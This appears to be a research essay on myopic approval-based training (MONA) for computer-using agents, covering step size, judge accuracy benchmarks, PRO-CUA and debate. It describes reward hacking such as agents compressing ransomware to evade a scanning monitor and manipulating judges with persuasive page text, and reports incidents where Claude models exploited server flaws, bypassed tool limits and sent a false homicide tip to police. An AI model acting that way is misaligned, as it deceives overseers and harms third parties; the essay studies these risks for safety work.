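A larger step can turn a multi-step hack into a single-step one, as the earlier example of the false confirmation shows. With form-sized steps, the agent sends the message in one step and marks the task as finished in another, so it gets no credit for the message when the trainers' search of the inbox succeeds. If the whole booking is one step, the agent does the same things, but the reward from the search arrives in the same step as the message, so training reinforces sending it. The coding experiment would have changed in the same way if the team had treated the tests and the code as one submission.

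Farquhar and colleagues describe a more serious case that depends on the same boundary. They imagine an agent that is being trained to make a profit through computer use and discovers it can do so by sending ransomware in phishing emails. A simple monitor scans outgoing code, and the trainers penalise the agent when the monitor raises an alarm. Ordinary RL may then teach the agent to compress the malicious code so that the scanner misses it. MONA would not, because compressing the code looks no more useful to the supervisor than leaving it alone, even if the supervisor has never thought about compression. This holds only if compressing and sending are separate steps. If one step covers both, compression avoids the penalty within that step, and MONA reinforces it too.

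Larger steps also take less work to supervise, so a developer will be tempted to stretch them. The number of actions in a step is a poor measure of what the step can do. One click can pay a deposit and one typed command can delete a folder, while a hundred clicks through a restaurant's photographs change nothing. Even a single action may therefore exceed the limit on harm, and dividing the task into smaller steps won't help.

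### Everything between two actions in the world

In Holden Karnofsky's version of the idea, as Byrnes reconstructs it in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*, a step ends whenever the agent acts on the outside world. The agent thinks for up to some maximum time, acts, and repeats. While it thinks, it can read a stored copy of the web but can't contact people or send data over the internet. It then proposes something it can't do in this closed environment, which may be a task for people or an instruction that a simple program could carry out, such as sending a particular email or typing a command on a server.

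All the thinking that leads to a proposal counts as one step, however long it takes. The agent could think for five hours in a way nobody can follow and then propose sending an email, and the trainers would evaluate only that proposal.

For a small fraction of proposals, the trainers freeze the agent before the proposed action is carried out and evaluate how reasonable the proposal looks, perhaps by comparing it with others that the agent generates from the same point. The resulting update applies only to what the agent did since completing its previous step, and treats everything earlier as fixed. Training therefore never passes credit back through a real action and its consequences.

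If trainers audit one proposal in a hundred, the agent learns from that one and carries out the other ninety-nine unchecked. The audits influence what the agent tends to propose, but they do not filter out harmful actions. Kokotajlo's scheme scores every action, which costs more but gives the supervisor a chance to stop each one.

On a live booking site, this rule allows only very short action sequences. Even opening a page sends a request to the restaurant's server, so every click that loads a page ends a step. Shah's hundred-action step would break the rule, because credit would flow back through dozens of real clicks and the website's responses to them. But Karnofsky's agent could spend an hour studying a stored copy of the site before each click.

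Ought's version of process supervision scores the reasoning itself. Byrnes gives the example of a system that has to find a cheaper way to make lidar, the laser distance sensors used in some cars. The system prints out its ideas and plans as it works, and people periodically pick a printout and evaluate it. A participant in the January exchange suggested something similar for models that reason at length before answering. Human raters would compare two possible next steps and mark down a leap they couldn't follow, even a correct one, if several smaller steps could reach the same conclusion. Karnofsky's rule would not penalize that leap.

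Byrnes at first assumed that Karnofsky's scheme must also limit the hidden processing between printouts, but later concluded that it does not. Byrnes also doubts that readable printouts reveal how a system works, because hidden processing produces each one. A computer-using agent writes a short thought before each click, so its developers must also decide whether to score the thought as well as the click. Scoring both discourages reasoning that people can't follow, but it also teaches the agent to write thoughts that score well, which may not be what led to the click.

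If its thinking isn't scored, an agent with hours to think benefits from anything that raises the score of its proposal, including working out how the auditors will react. Byrnes accepts that this trains the agent to propose steps that look better than they are, and expects careful audits to reduce the effect but not eliminate it.

### The mistaken click on "Menu"

The size of a step also determines when the supervisor can score it. A judge can evaluate one click before the software carries it out. It can't do this for a step of a hundred clicks, because the agent chooses each click after seeing the screen that the previous one produced. The judge has to score either a record of clicks already made or a plan that the agent may need to change.

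When each step is a single click, the developer can choose what the judge sees. Shah argues that the agent can recover from a mistaken click on "Menu". If the judge scores each click in advance, as in Kokotajlo's sketch, that argument depends on the judge seeing the history. Once the agent has gone back, the home page looks exactly as it did before the mistake. A judge that saw only the current screen would have the same reasons to approve "Menu" as before, and the agent could alternate between the two pages indefinitely. A judge with the history can see that the agent has already visited the menu and gained nothing from it.

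Some arithmetic supports Shah's view that an agent with a fallible judge would be inefficient but not useless. Suppose the booking needs thirty correct clicks, and each wrong click takes the agent one page further from the end. An agent that chooses correctly 95 percent of the time advances by 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90 pages per click on average, and finishes after about 30 / 0.90 ≈ 33 clicks. One that chooses correctly 80 percent of the time needs about 30 / 0.60 = 50 clicks. This assumes that errors are independent, so it does not cover a judge that approves "Menu" on every visit.

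Shah would still show the judge the screen that immediately follows each action before asking for a score. If a click on "Menu" brought up dishes instead of a booking form, the judge could mark it down at once. It would not have to guess where an ambiguous link leads or whether a button works. Shah recommended this mostly because it seemed safe and should prevent a lot of simple errors.

### A reason to influence the next screen

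Strictly speaking, this recommendation conflicts with the rule that approval must not depend on an action's observed consequences. But the judge sees only the next screen and still has to predict everything after it. By the control-incentive theorem, a MONA agent already has an incentive to control the state that its current action produces, and no incentive to control later ones.

But when the judge also sees the result of a click, the agent can influence its score through the page that opens, as well as through its choice of click and any explanation that comes with it. Suppose two links lead to the same booking form, and one of them first opens a page with the banner "You're almost done!" If the banner makes the judge slightly more generous, clicks on that link will tend to score above the group's average, and the agent will learn to prefer the detour. Some pages may also contain text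 that their owners wrote to influence AI systems. The agent can add text itself on the many sites that repeat a search term at the top of the results. Typing "table confirmed" into the search box would put those words on the next screen.

An agent can do each of these things in one step. But it has no incentive to write a persuasive note in one step and open it for the judge in a later one, because it gets no credit for the preparation. Large steps remove this protection, because in a single step of a hundred actions the agent can write the note, save it and open it, and receive credit for all three. Each of Shah's recommendations is fairly safe for a weak agent, but together they give a stronger one much more opportunity to manipulate its judge.

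One possible remedy is to let the next screen lower a score but never raise it. The agent would then gain nothing from opening a page that makes its action look good, though it would still have a reason to avoid pages that look bad. For a weak agent on ordinary websites, showing the judge the next screen probably helps more than it harms, because wrong guesses about links are likely to be much more common than errors caused by a misleading banner.

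### Undoing an action

Another participant in the January exchange suggested letting the overseer look at the result, say "oops" and roll the action back, wherever the software allows it. Trainers who run the agent on a virtual computer with a copy of the website can do this by saving the state of both before each action and restoring it afterwards, rather than having the agent click the back button. They can then try all eight candidate actions from the same starting point and show the judge the eight resulting screens. For the thirty-action booking, that means executing 240 actions, only thirty of which are in the agent's final path.

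But rolling back every mistake would undermine Shah's argument about repair. If the trainers undo each click on "Menu", the agent gets no practice in going back from the menu page. It might then do badly after a mistake on a real website, where nobody restores the earlier state, so the trainers would have to leave some mistakes in place.

Other actions can't be undone at all. Clicking the back button after paying a non-refundable deposit does not return the money, and restoring the agent's computer does not remove a sent email from the recipient's inbox. If the judge waits for the next screen, it is too late to prevent such an action. The judge has to evaluate the action in advance, as in Kokotajlo's sketch, and the software has to hold the action until the judge approves it.

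Developers can make some irreversible actions reversible. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of preventing a computer-using agent from fully deleting a file. They compare this with agents that manage workloads in data centres, where engineers can define a safe range and let the agent act freely within it. They doubt that this will be enough for general computer use, because there are usually many ways to do the same thing. For example, an agent that can't delete a file may still be able to overwrite it with an empty one.

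### Real websites

A developer can't roll back somebody else's website, and may not know which actions on it are harmful. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes what its Claude models did on real sites, some belonging to US federal, state and local agencies. Models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, and worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. They also used link-shortening services to get around limits in their page-fetching tool, which is the weakness that Farquhar and colleagues see in safe ranges. Anthropic thinks the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact.

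The sensitive form was for tips to the police. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 was told to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages, one of which concerned an unsolved homicide. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms in general. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the website contained none. It sent the tip on July 18, and the police never investigated it because a filter had flagged it as spam. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) quotes the police telling reporters that such cases "involve real victims, grieving families".

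These incidents show that a judge could miss harm if it looked only at the next screen. Websites commonly respond to a submitted form with a thank-you page, which a judge could easily take as a sign that the task had gone well. To see the harm, the judge would have to consider who reads the tips. The incidents happened during evaluations and internal use, so they can't show how often an agent would do such things while training on a judge's approval.

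A training run would also involve far more actions than these tests. Kokotajlo imagined a trillion. If one in a billion were as bad as the false tip, the run would produce a thousand such actions. Carrying out every candidate would make this worse, because the software would also execute proposals that the judge later rejected.

Bot Mutiny reports that after the incidents, Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. Checks before execution are also feasible. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that blocks a model's attempt to escape its test environment before the tool call runs.

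On a live site, a developer could ask the judge to score eight proposed actions and let the software carry out only the best one. PRO-CUA, a training method for computer-using agents, likewise scores actions that the software never executes. But the judge can see the next screen only for the action that was carried out. If that screen shows a poor result, the action may score below proposals that would have turned out worse, because the judge never saw their results. To compare all eight fairly, the developer must either withhold the next screen for every one or train on a copy of the website. On a copy, actions can be rolled back and mistakes do no harm, but the judge still has to recognise the mistakes, because an agent whose false police tip is approved there may later send one to the real police.

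## Judges of single computer actions: accuracy and training results

The agent learns to do what the judge approves, so training results depend heavily on how often the judge is right. Since late 2025, several groups have measured how well existing models tell good computer actions from bad ones. A few have also trained agents on scores for individual actions, and one of these experiments comes close to Kokotajlo's sketch.

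### Finding the errors in a finished attempt

*SeekJudge* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduced CUAStepBench, the most detailed test so far. It contains 278 attempts at tasks in 177 applications on phones, desktop computers and the web. Human annotators labelled all 5,634 actions the agents took and marked about 500 as errors.

Because errors are rare, accuracy is a poor measure of a judge. A judge that approved every action would be right about 91 percent of the time but would never find an error. Wan and colleagues therefore measure how well judges find errors. Precision is the share of flagged actions that are errors, recall is the share of errors that the judge flags, and F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). A judge that approves everything has a recall and an F1 of zero.

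SeekJudge, the team's own judge, first writes a timeline of the attempt. Then, for up to eight rounds, it examines one screenshot at a time to answer specific questions before it labels the actions. The team chose this design because judges miss details when they read many screenshots together. In one test, the F1 of a judge's verdicts on whole attempts fell from 68 to 61 as the team added screenshots from the same attempt, even though the decisive one was always included.

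Wan and colleagues compared SeekJudge with two earlier judges, CUAJudge and OS-Themis, and gave both SeekJudge's instructions for labelling steps. In October, Shang, Liu and colleagues (2026) introduced another judge in *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents*. It divides an attempt at a task into groups of actions that share a subgoal, such as filling in a form. It then scores each action by how well it served the subgoal and how well the subgoal served the task.

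| Judge | Underlying model | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeekJudge | DeepSeek-V4-Pro with Gemini 3.0 Flash | 48.7 | 43.0 | 45.7 |
| Shang and colleagues | Qwen3.6-27B | 30.6 | 57.2 | 39.9 |
| SeekJudge | SeekJudge-9B | 44.5 | 33.1 | 38.0 |
| CUAJudge | GPT-5-mini | 49.5 | 30.6 | 37.9 |
| SeekJudge | Qwen3-VL-8B | 41.4 | 20.4 | 27.3 |
| CUAJudge | Qwen3-VL-8B | 66.7 | 12.6 | 21.2 |
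| OS-Themis | Qwen3-VL-8B | 17.0 | 14.2 | 15.5 |

(The "MyJudge" entry on SeekJudge's *CUAStepBench Leaderboard* is a template for submissions, not a result.)

The judge with the highest F1 missed 57 percent of the errors, and about half of the actions it flagged were correct. If there were exactly 500 errors, it was wrong about roughly 511 actions, so it was no more accurate than a judge that approves everything, which would be wrong about 500.

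The best version of SeekJudge would still be a much better judge to train on than one that approves everything, from which the agent learns nothing. If an approved action earns 1 and a flagged one earns 0, SeekJudge would give good actions about 0.96 on average and bad ones about 0.57, and only that difference matters when comparing candidate actions. Shang and colleagues' judge flags so many good actions that its accuracy is only about 85 percent, yet its averages of about 0.87 and 0.43 are slightly further apart. But these averages don't distinguish random mistakes from ones that a judge repeats whenever the same situation recurs.

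The judges in the table had an easier task than Kokotajlo's judge in one respect, because they read the whole attempt, including what happened after each action. The labels also depend on later events. Annotators marked an action as an error only if it harmed the final result or a later action relied on its wrong result. If an agent clicks "Menu" by mistake and then goes back, the click counts as correct. A judge that scores actions in advance should give that click a low score, but this would count as a false alarm on the benchmark. The test was unusually hard in another respect, because the team deliberately kept attempts whose success was difficult to determine from the screenshots.

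An earlier benchmark, the Youtu-Agent Team's *CUARewardBench* (2025), has labels for only 346 actions, but the team selected actions that mattered to the task. The 182 good actions advance the task but are not obvious choices, and the 164 bad ones set it back but look reasonable. A judge that approved every action would be right 53 percent of the time. Shang and colleagues list accuracies of 77.7 and 74.9 percent for GPT-5 with two different sets of instructions, and 81.3 percent for their own judge.

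GPT-5 was much more lenient with the first set of instructions than with the second. With the first, it approved 92 percent of the good actions and 38 percent of the bad ones. With the second, it approved 65 percent and 14 percent. The gap between the approval rates for good and bad actions was similar, 54 points with the first set and 51 with the second, so the two judges might be about equally useful for training.

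The Youtu-Agent Team mostly left redundant actions out of the benchmark because annotators found them hard to identify reliably. Redundant actions are similar to the ones Kokotajlo worried about, which look sensible but accomplish nothing, so the benchmark gives little evidence on whether a judge would notice such actions.

### Scoring an action before it happens

*OS-Oracle* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) tested judges under conditions closer to the proposal. A small agent proposed one action for each of 738 screens from phones, websites and desktop software, and human experts labelled these actions. The judge saw the instruction, the history and the current screenshot, and had to decide whether the action was right without knowing what it would do.

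The team also trained a judge with 7 billion parameters for this task. Correct actions are easy to collect from demonstrations, but incorrect ones are scarce, so the team made about 150,000 of them. It inserted typing before the click that activates a text box, repeated clicks that had already worked, moved clicks to the wrong button, and ended tasks too early. The judge did better than the other open models on the 738 proposals, and better than proprietary ones too on the phone screens. When it checked an existing agent's actions during OSWorld, a standard set of desktop tasks, the agent's success rate rose from 29.2 to 31.0 percent.

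During training, Wu and colleagues noticed that the judge sometimes wrote reasons that supported an action and then marked it wrong, so they added a reward for verdicts that matched the reasons. A developer who plans to let a judge write thousands of tokens of reasoning about each action would have to check for the same problem, since the agent learns from the judge's score, not its reasons.

*Vanguard* (Mao, Fan and colleagues, 2026) reports a stronger result with a judge that writes no reasoning. A 2-billion-parameter model proposed four actions on each screen. The judge, a separate commercial model, looked at the screenshot and estimated the probability that each action was right. If the highest probability passed a threshold, the agent took that action. Otherwise, an 8-billion-parameter model chose the action.

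On steps from websites that the team had not used for tuning, the small model alone chose the right action 43.8 percent of the time, and the larger model alone 63.3 percent. Together, the two models reached 66.8 percent, with the larger model choosing only 23 percent of the actions. When the larger model did the judging instead, they reached 65.1 percent. Picking one of the four proposals at random gave 42.6 percent, so the improvement did not come from having more proposals.

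This result supports the assumption that a weak agent's proposals often include a good action that a judge can recognise. It also depended on the judge seeing the right screen, since the combination did no better than the larger model alone without the screenshot, and significantly worse with a screenshot from another task. However, Mao and colleagues used the judge to select actions while the agent was working, not to train it. Their web test marked eight possible elements on each screen and counted an action as right only if it matched a recorded one, which is simpler than judging any action an agent might invent.

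### Good process and failed tasks

Much of the research on computer-use judges concerns whole attempts. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 models on 1,019 attempts, which three annotators had each labelled as successes or failures. The benchmark has no labels for individual steps. The best judge, Claude Opus 4.8, was right on 89.7 percent of the attempts. On a harder subset of 284 attempts, it was right on only 69.7 percent, and calling every attempt in that subset a failure would have scored just as well.

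In two-thirds of the mistakes, the judges accepted an incomplete task as finished. They seemed to rely heavily on what the agent wrote. Removing the text of the agent's thoughts and actions changed 22.7 percent of the verdicts, while changing which screenshots the judge saw changed only 5 to 7 percent. A judge of single actions might be less influenced by the agent's text, because its verdict does not depend on a final claim of success. But if it reads the agent's thought before each click, it could make the same kind of mistake at every click, or thirty times in a booking that takes thirty clicks.

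Even with a perfect verdict on the outcome, a developer would not know how well the agent had worked. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) use a judge, the Universal Verifier, that scores process and outcome separately. It writes a list of criteria from the instruction before it reads the attempt, then finds the most relevant screenshots for each criterion. The process score is the share of points the agent earns on these criteria. The outcome score is 1 if a reasonable user would consider the task done, and 0 otherwise.

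The process and outcome scores differ mainly when something outside the agent's control prevents success. An agent that finds the right product but then reaches a login page without having a password gets full process credit and fails on outcome. So does an agent that searches properly for a restaurant table on Friday, finds none left and tells the user. Training on outcomes would discourage everything the second agent did, while training on approval could reward it. Rosset and colleagues still deduct process points for avoidable failures, such as giving up after one try or claiming success without evidence.

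Agents often pass on process but fail on outcome. Among 599 attempts by one agent at a varied set of web tasks, the Universal Verifier passed 39.6 percent on process and 23.2 percent on outcome. For a stronger agent, the figures were 63.5 and 39.9 percent. So a judge of steps may still be right when it disagrees with the final result, and a developer can't measure its quality by how well its scores predict success.

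Human labels are also an imperfect check. Rosset and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Pairs of human annotators scored 0.53 to 0.57 on outcome but only 0.36 to 0.45 on process. The Universal Verifier agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. The verifier's process score covers a whole attempt, and annotators might agree more readily about one click. Still, the result suggests that people can reasonably disagree about what good work on a computer is, and a judge trained on their ratings would reflect that disagreement.

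*AgentRewardBench*, a 2025 collection of 1,302 attempts labelled by experts, illustrates how much a judge's measured accuracy depends on the standard for success. Rosset and colleagues report that no model-based judge in its original tests exceeded 70 percent precision. But when they applied their own rules to 30 attempts that the benchmark's annotators had labelled successful, they considered eight to be failures.

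### What step errors do to a task

The earlier figure of 21 percent success, for an agent that gets each of thirty actions right 95 percent of the time, assumed that every error is fatal. Most wrong clicks are not, and the result changes quickly once the agent can repair some of them. If a share f of errors can't be repaired, the chance of completing n actions is

(1 − 0.05 × f)<sup>n</sup>

| Share of errors that are fatal | Success over 30 actions | Success over 100 actions |
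|---|---|---|
| All | 21% | 0.6% |
| Half | 47% | 8% |
| One in five | 74% | 37% |
| One in ten | 86% | 61% |

The calculation ignores the extra actions that repairs require and treats errors as independent, but it still shows how Kokotajlo's worry and Shah's optimism can both be reasonable. A restaurant booking is short and almost every mistake in it can be undone, so a mediocre judge may be good enough. A task of several hundred actions, a few of them irreversible, needs a far better judge, particularly for those few.

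The same formula gives a rough estimate of how much a judge could help. Suppose training removed only the errors that the best version of SeekJudge catches, which is 43 percent of them. The error rate would fall from 5 to 2.85 percent. Over thirty actions, success would rise from 21 to 42 percent if every error were fatal, and from 74 to 84 percent if one in five were. More training would not improve on this, because the remaining errors would be ones the judge approves. The estimate also assumes that the judge catches fatal errors as often as harmless ones, which none of these benchmarks measured.

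### PRO-CUA

The closest published experiment to Kokotajlo's sketch is *PRO-CUA* (He, Yang and colleagues, May 2026), which trained agents with 4 and 8 billion parameters to use websites, rewarding each action with a judge's score. The paper presents the method as a way to reduce expensive interaction with live websites and simplify credit assignment, not as a safety measure.

Training alternates between two stages. In the first, the agent attempts 256 tasks on live websites, taking up to 20 actions on each, and the program saves the screens the agent reaches. In the second, the program works offline from the saved screens. For each screen, the agent proposes several new actions, a judge marks each one as correct or incorrect, and a group-relative update makes the approved actions more likely. He and colleagues ran ten rounds, so the agent encountered at most 51,200 screens, compared with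 the trillion actions that Kokotajlo imagined.

The judge sees the instruction, the history, the proposed action and the current screenshot, marked to show where the action would land. It can't see the next screen because the proposed actions are not executed. It is instructed to perform a "mental rollout" of the action's likely effects, consider alternatives, and reject the action if a strictly better one exists. Each action's update uses only that action's score, so the agent gets no credit for anything that happens later. In MONA's terms, the reward consists entirely of approval.

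He and colleagues kept screens only from attempts in which the agent declared the task finished within the limit, whether or not its answer was right. They did this to avoid filling the training data with copies of a page on which the agent was stuck. But it also gave the agent less practice at escaping from such pages, and Shah's argument about repairing mistakes depends on that practice.

To test the judge as a source of reward, the team compared it with a simple rule. The rule gives credit when a proposed action matches the action the agent took in a successful attempt: the same type of action, similar text and a click within the same element. It can't be used on failed attempts, so for this comparison the team trained every agent on screens from successful ones. On WebVoyager, a set of tasks on live websites, the 4B agent succeeded as follows:

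| Source of reward | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No further training | 27.5% |
| Match with a successful attempt | 34.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B as judge | 36.6% |
| GPT-5-mini as judge | 36.8% |

The weaker judge was the same size as the agent and from the same model family, yet its scores improved the agent considerably. This partly answers the reader who asked Shah why anyone would train an agent if the supervising model could choose the clicks itself. A model that completes about a quarter of the tasks can apparently recognise better actions than it usually takes. But part of the improvement may have come from using only successful attempts, since selecting screens from those attempts already introduced information about results.

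GPT-5-mini approved about half of the actions and Qwen3-VL-4B more than 70 percent, but the agents trained with these two judges ended up almost equally good. As expected, general leniency did little harm. He and colleagues also argue that training tolerates a noisy judge better than selecting actions at run time does. They reason that the update averages over many screens, so no single mistake decides what the agent does, but this holds only for random mistakes.

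In the main experiment, the judge scored screens from failed attempts too. The team compared the result with imitating all the actions in successful attempts and with using the matching rule. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Agent and training | WebVoyager | Mind2Web-Live | Online-Mind2Web |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, no further training | 27.5 | 18.1 | 16.7 |
| 4B, imitation | 29.7 | 26.4 | 23.7 |
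| 4B, matching rule | 34.7 | 27.8 | 29.9 |
| 4B, PRO-CUA | 42.4 | 34.7 | 28.8 |
| 8B, no further training | 25.6 | 20.8 | 12.2 |
| 8B, imitation | 31.8 | 23.6 | 26.9 |
| 8B, matching rule | 33.8 | 25.0 | 26.2 |
| 8B, PRO-CUA | 43.2 | 30.6 | 28.2 |

PRO-CUA did best in five of the six comparisons. The exception was the 4B agent on Online-Mind2Web, where the matching rule reached 29.9 percent and PRO-CUA 28.8. The improvement was largest on WebVoyager, whose tasks most resembled the training tasks. The percentages on Mind2Web-Live fit a test of only 72 tasks, in which case PRO-CUA's seemingly substantial lead over the matching rule was five tasks with the 4B agent and four with the 8B agent.

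Most of the judge's advantage on WebVoyager seems to come from having more training data. When both methods used only successful attempts, the judge beat the rule by about two points. Adding screens from failed attempts gained nearly six more. The judge does not need to know an attempt's result, so it can find useful actions in failed attempts, which the other two methods discard. This could matter a great deal for a weak agent, since most of its attempts fail.

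GPT-5 used the screenshots and the agent's final answer to judge whether each test attempt had succeeded. Rosset and colleagues found that WebVoyager's automatic evaluation, run with GPT-5.2, accepted 10 percent of failed attempts in one set and 28 percent in another. An agent trained to score well with one model might also have learned to score well with another without completing more tasks. A program that checked the final state of each website would have given stronger evidence, but such checks are hard to build for websites run by others.

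WebSTAR, an earlier project by He, used judgments of individual steps to filter expert demonstrations, then trained an agent to imitate the roughly 100,000 steps it kept. The 7B version reached 47.0 percent on WebVoyager, more than PRO-CUA's 8B agent, but only 17.0 percent on each of the other two benchmarks. The comparison is loose because the projects started from different models. Filtering avoids some of the danger of training on a judge, since the agent never searches for actions that raise the judge's score, but it can't teach the agent anything that the experts didn't do.

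PRO-CUA makes it fairly credible that a judge without foreknowledge can teach an agent useful web actions, but it does not test the parts of the proposal that matter most for safety. A single model judged the actions without a debate, and the team did not look for reward hacking. Even if they had, ten rounds may have been too few for small agents to discover a judge's weaknesses. All the tasks were on the web. The team also did not train an agent with ordinary RL on outcomes, so the experiment does not show whether training on approval can match it, a question on which Shah took no position.

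### Judge scores alongside outcome reward

No published study appears to compare an agent trained only on a judge's scores for single actions with one trained by outcome-based RL using the same compute. The closest studies add such scores to a reward for the whole attempt.

Shang and colleagues trained several versions of a 7-billion-parameter agent on OSWorld tasks in Chrome and two office programs. A script checked the final state of the computer after each attempt. One version learned from that result alone, so every action in an attempt had the same advantage. For the others, the team calculated a second advantage from a judge's score for each action and added half of it to the first. Averaged over three evaluation runs, the agent succeeded on 22.6 percent of tasks before this training and 30.4 percent after training on outcomes alone. Adding SeekJudge's scores raised success to 31.4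 percent, and using scores from the team's own judge instead raised it to 34.5 percent.

So a judge's scores can help even when a reliable outcome is available. But Shang and colleagues' judge scored each attempt's actions only after the attempt was over, using later actions to help score earlier ones. It also called a model with 27 billion parameters several times per attempt, while training on outcomes needed only the script. With equal compute, the outcome-trained agent could have made more attempts, which might have closed some of the four-point gap.

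*Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026) reports a similar result for an agent that analyses data. The agent trained with process rewards scored 78.73 percent on one benchmark and 64.84 percent on another, ahead of the agent trained on outcomes alone. After about 200 updates, the outcome-trained agent had begun to use a narrow range of actions and its reward stopped rising, while the other agent kept exploring and improving. Continued exploration is a plausible advantage of more detailed rewards, but data analysis mostly involves writing code, and this experiment did not remove outcomes from training either.

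Wan and colleagues replaced the script's reward with SeekJudge altogether. They trained two agents on Chrome, presentation and operating-system tasks, then used the script only to measure success. Averaged over both agents and all three kinds of task, the judge's reward led to 3.3 points more success on new tasks than the script's reward, with a standard error of about 1.15 points. The script's reward did better on the training tasks. There were only 12 to 24 of those for each kind of software, so the agents trained on it may have learned solutions that did not carry over. (The judge's pass rate also rose 4.2 points more than the script's during training of one agent, a possible sign that it was exploiting the judge.)

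This is good evidence that a model can replace a hand-written check, but the reward still depended on the whole attempt. SeekJudge scored each attempt and added a bonus based on the average score of its actions, and every action in the attempt received the same advantage. The team had also fitted the attempt score to about 1,000 examples labelled by the script.

Wan and colleagues then tried also giving each action its own score. On new tasks in the three kinds of software, one agent's success rate changed by −1.7, +1.5 and −10.0 points, an average drop of 3.4 points. The other agent's changed by −4.9, −4.6 and +10.3 points, so its average barely changed. Rewarding individual actions brought no consistent benefit in this experiment, even though the judge had seen how every attempt ended. Shang and colleagues did get a benefit from SeekJudge's scores for individual actions, but only one percentage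 point.

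## Debate between models about one action

The judge with the highest F1 on CUAStepBench missed 57 percent of the agents' errors. The debate in Kokotajlo's sketch might help, because a judge that would overlook the small print on a payment page may notice it when a model arguing against the payment quotes it.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed using debate to train AI systems on tasks too complicated for people to judge directly. They mostly discussed answers to questions, but noted that a system acting in an environment needs one debate per action, because it can choose each action only after taking the previous one. After training, the agent can act without the debates.

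### The protocol

A debate begins with the instruction, the history, the current screen and a proposed step. One debater argues for the step and another against it, and each may reply. The judge reads all of this and gives a score r between 0 and 1, which becomes the agent's reward. Kokotajlo did not specify how the debaters should learn. In the usual design, the supporter earns r and the opponent earns 1 − r. The judge either stays fixed or learns separately from human ratings.

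In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used a version of this design on mathematics problems. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model provides the reward. They sampled the judge eight times and set r to the share of votes in favour, which gives a smoother reward than a single yes-or-no verdict. The model that wrote a solution was also its supporter. If a computer-using agent were trained this way, the explanation it writes before a click would be the opening speech, so training would reward persuasive explanations as well as good clicks. A separate supporter avoids some of this, because the developer can discard it after training.

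The whole debate is part of the step it evaluates. Nothing happens on the website between speeches, and the agent still gets no credit for later steps. But the verdict reinforces everything a debater said during the debate, so a debater can learn to make a remark in its opening speech that sets up a trick in its reply. MONA doesn't protect against this, because both speeches fall within a single step.

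### A non-refundable deposit

Suppose the agent has filled in a restaurant's booking form for four people on Friday at seven. On the last page, the restaurant requires a non-refundable $40 deposit and says it will hold the table for ten minutes. The agent proposes to click "Confirm and pay", which would charge the user's saved card.

The supporter says that the date, time and party size are correct, and that the user asked for a booking, not a list of options. The opponent quotes the word "non-refundable" and points out that the instruction doesn't mention paying. The supporter replies that people who save a card expect the agent to use it. The opponent replies that ten minutes is enough time to ask the user.

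The judge can check most of these points against the screen and the instruction, but not the claim about what people with saved cards expect. Two of its eight samples approve the click, so r is 0.25. The rewards are:

| Party | Reward |
|---|---|
| Agent | 0.25 |
| Supporter | 0.25 |
| Opponent | 0.75 |
| Judge | None |

For the same screen, the agent also proposes asking the user about the deposit. The opponent now has to argue that a question wastes time, and seven of the judge's eight samples approve the step, so r is 0.875. If five of the agent's eight candidates pay and three ask, the mean reward is (5 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.875) / 8, or about 0.484. Paying then has an advantage of about −0.234 and asking about +0.391, so the update makes the agent more likely to ask.

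The software carries out neither step until the debates are over. The agent's reward for proposing to pay is 0.25 even if the user would happily have paid, because no one checks whether the user would have.

### Biddulph's version, with people

Biddulph described a fuller scheme for agents at or slightly above human level. It was originally meant for models that reason at length, but it also applies to computer use. A human rater sees a problem, an intended solution, the agent's work so far and two possible next steps, and chooses the better step. Two debaters each defend one step until the rater is convinced. A debater might point out that a step that looks insightful only rephrases something from 50,000 tokens earlier, or that a step is wrong but still brings the agent closer to the answer.

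The judge then learns to imitate the rater, and the debaters learn to persuade the judge that their assigned step is better. Another model learns to predict a score derived from the judge, and this score is the approval that trains the agent. People keep rating steps throughout training, so the judge keeps getting human verdicts on the new kinds of step the agent learns to propose. Irving and colleagues had similarly suggested replacing people's verdicts with a model's predictions of them to save human time. They expected that this model could be less capable than the debaters, since judging a debate should be easier than taking part in one.

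The raters would also give lower scores to steps they can't follow. For example, a single command that renames two hundred files by an obscure rule should score lower than several plainer commands that do the same thing. This restricts the agent, but it also means the debaters don't have to defend steps the raters can't understand.

The scheme uses debate because the agent's work can be long. A person can compare two clicks in a restaurant booking without help, but can't read a history of millions of tokens to find the sentence that makes one step redundant. Biddulph assumed that a rater helped by debaters would be hard enough to fool, and thought this fairly safe for agents below superhuman level with histories under a million tokens. The alternative is to judge results, and Biddulph thought it clearly easier to fool a person about the result of a task that took weeks than about one step.

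But the debaters learn to persuade, and could become very good at it. Each debater faces an equally skilled opponent, which helps the rater only if the side with the better case has an advantage.

There is some evidence that debate helps human judges. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) tested whether debate could lead judges to the truth despite their prior beliefs. With several human judges and weighted votes, accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 percent. Debate gave weaker language models no comparable benefit in most settings and sometimes lowered their accuracy, and adding more model judges did not help. This is a problem for Biddulph's scheme when a model takes over from the raters, because the model may learn which steps people chose without learning to use the arguments as they did.

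### Why the truth should win

Irving and colleagues base their method on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If this is true, liars usually lose, and the best strategy for both debaters is to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. Irving and colleagues consider it an empirical question whether the claim holds in a given setting.

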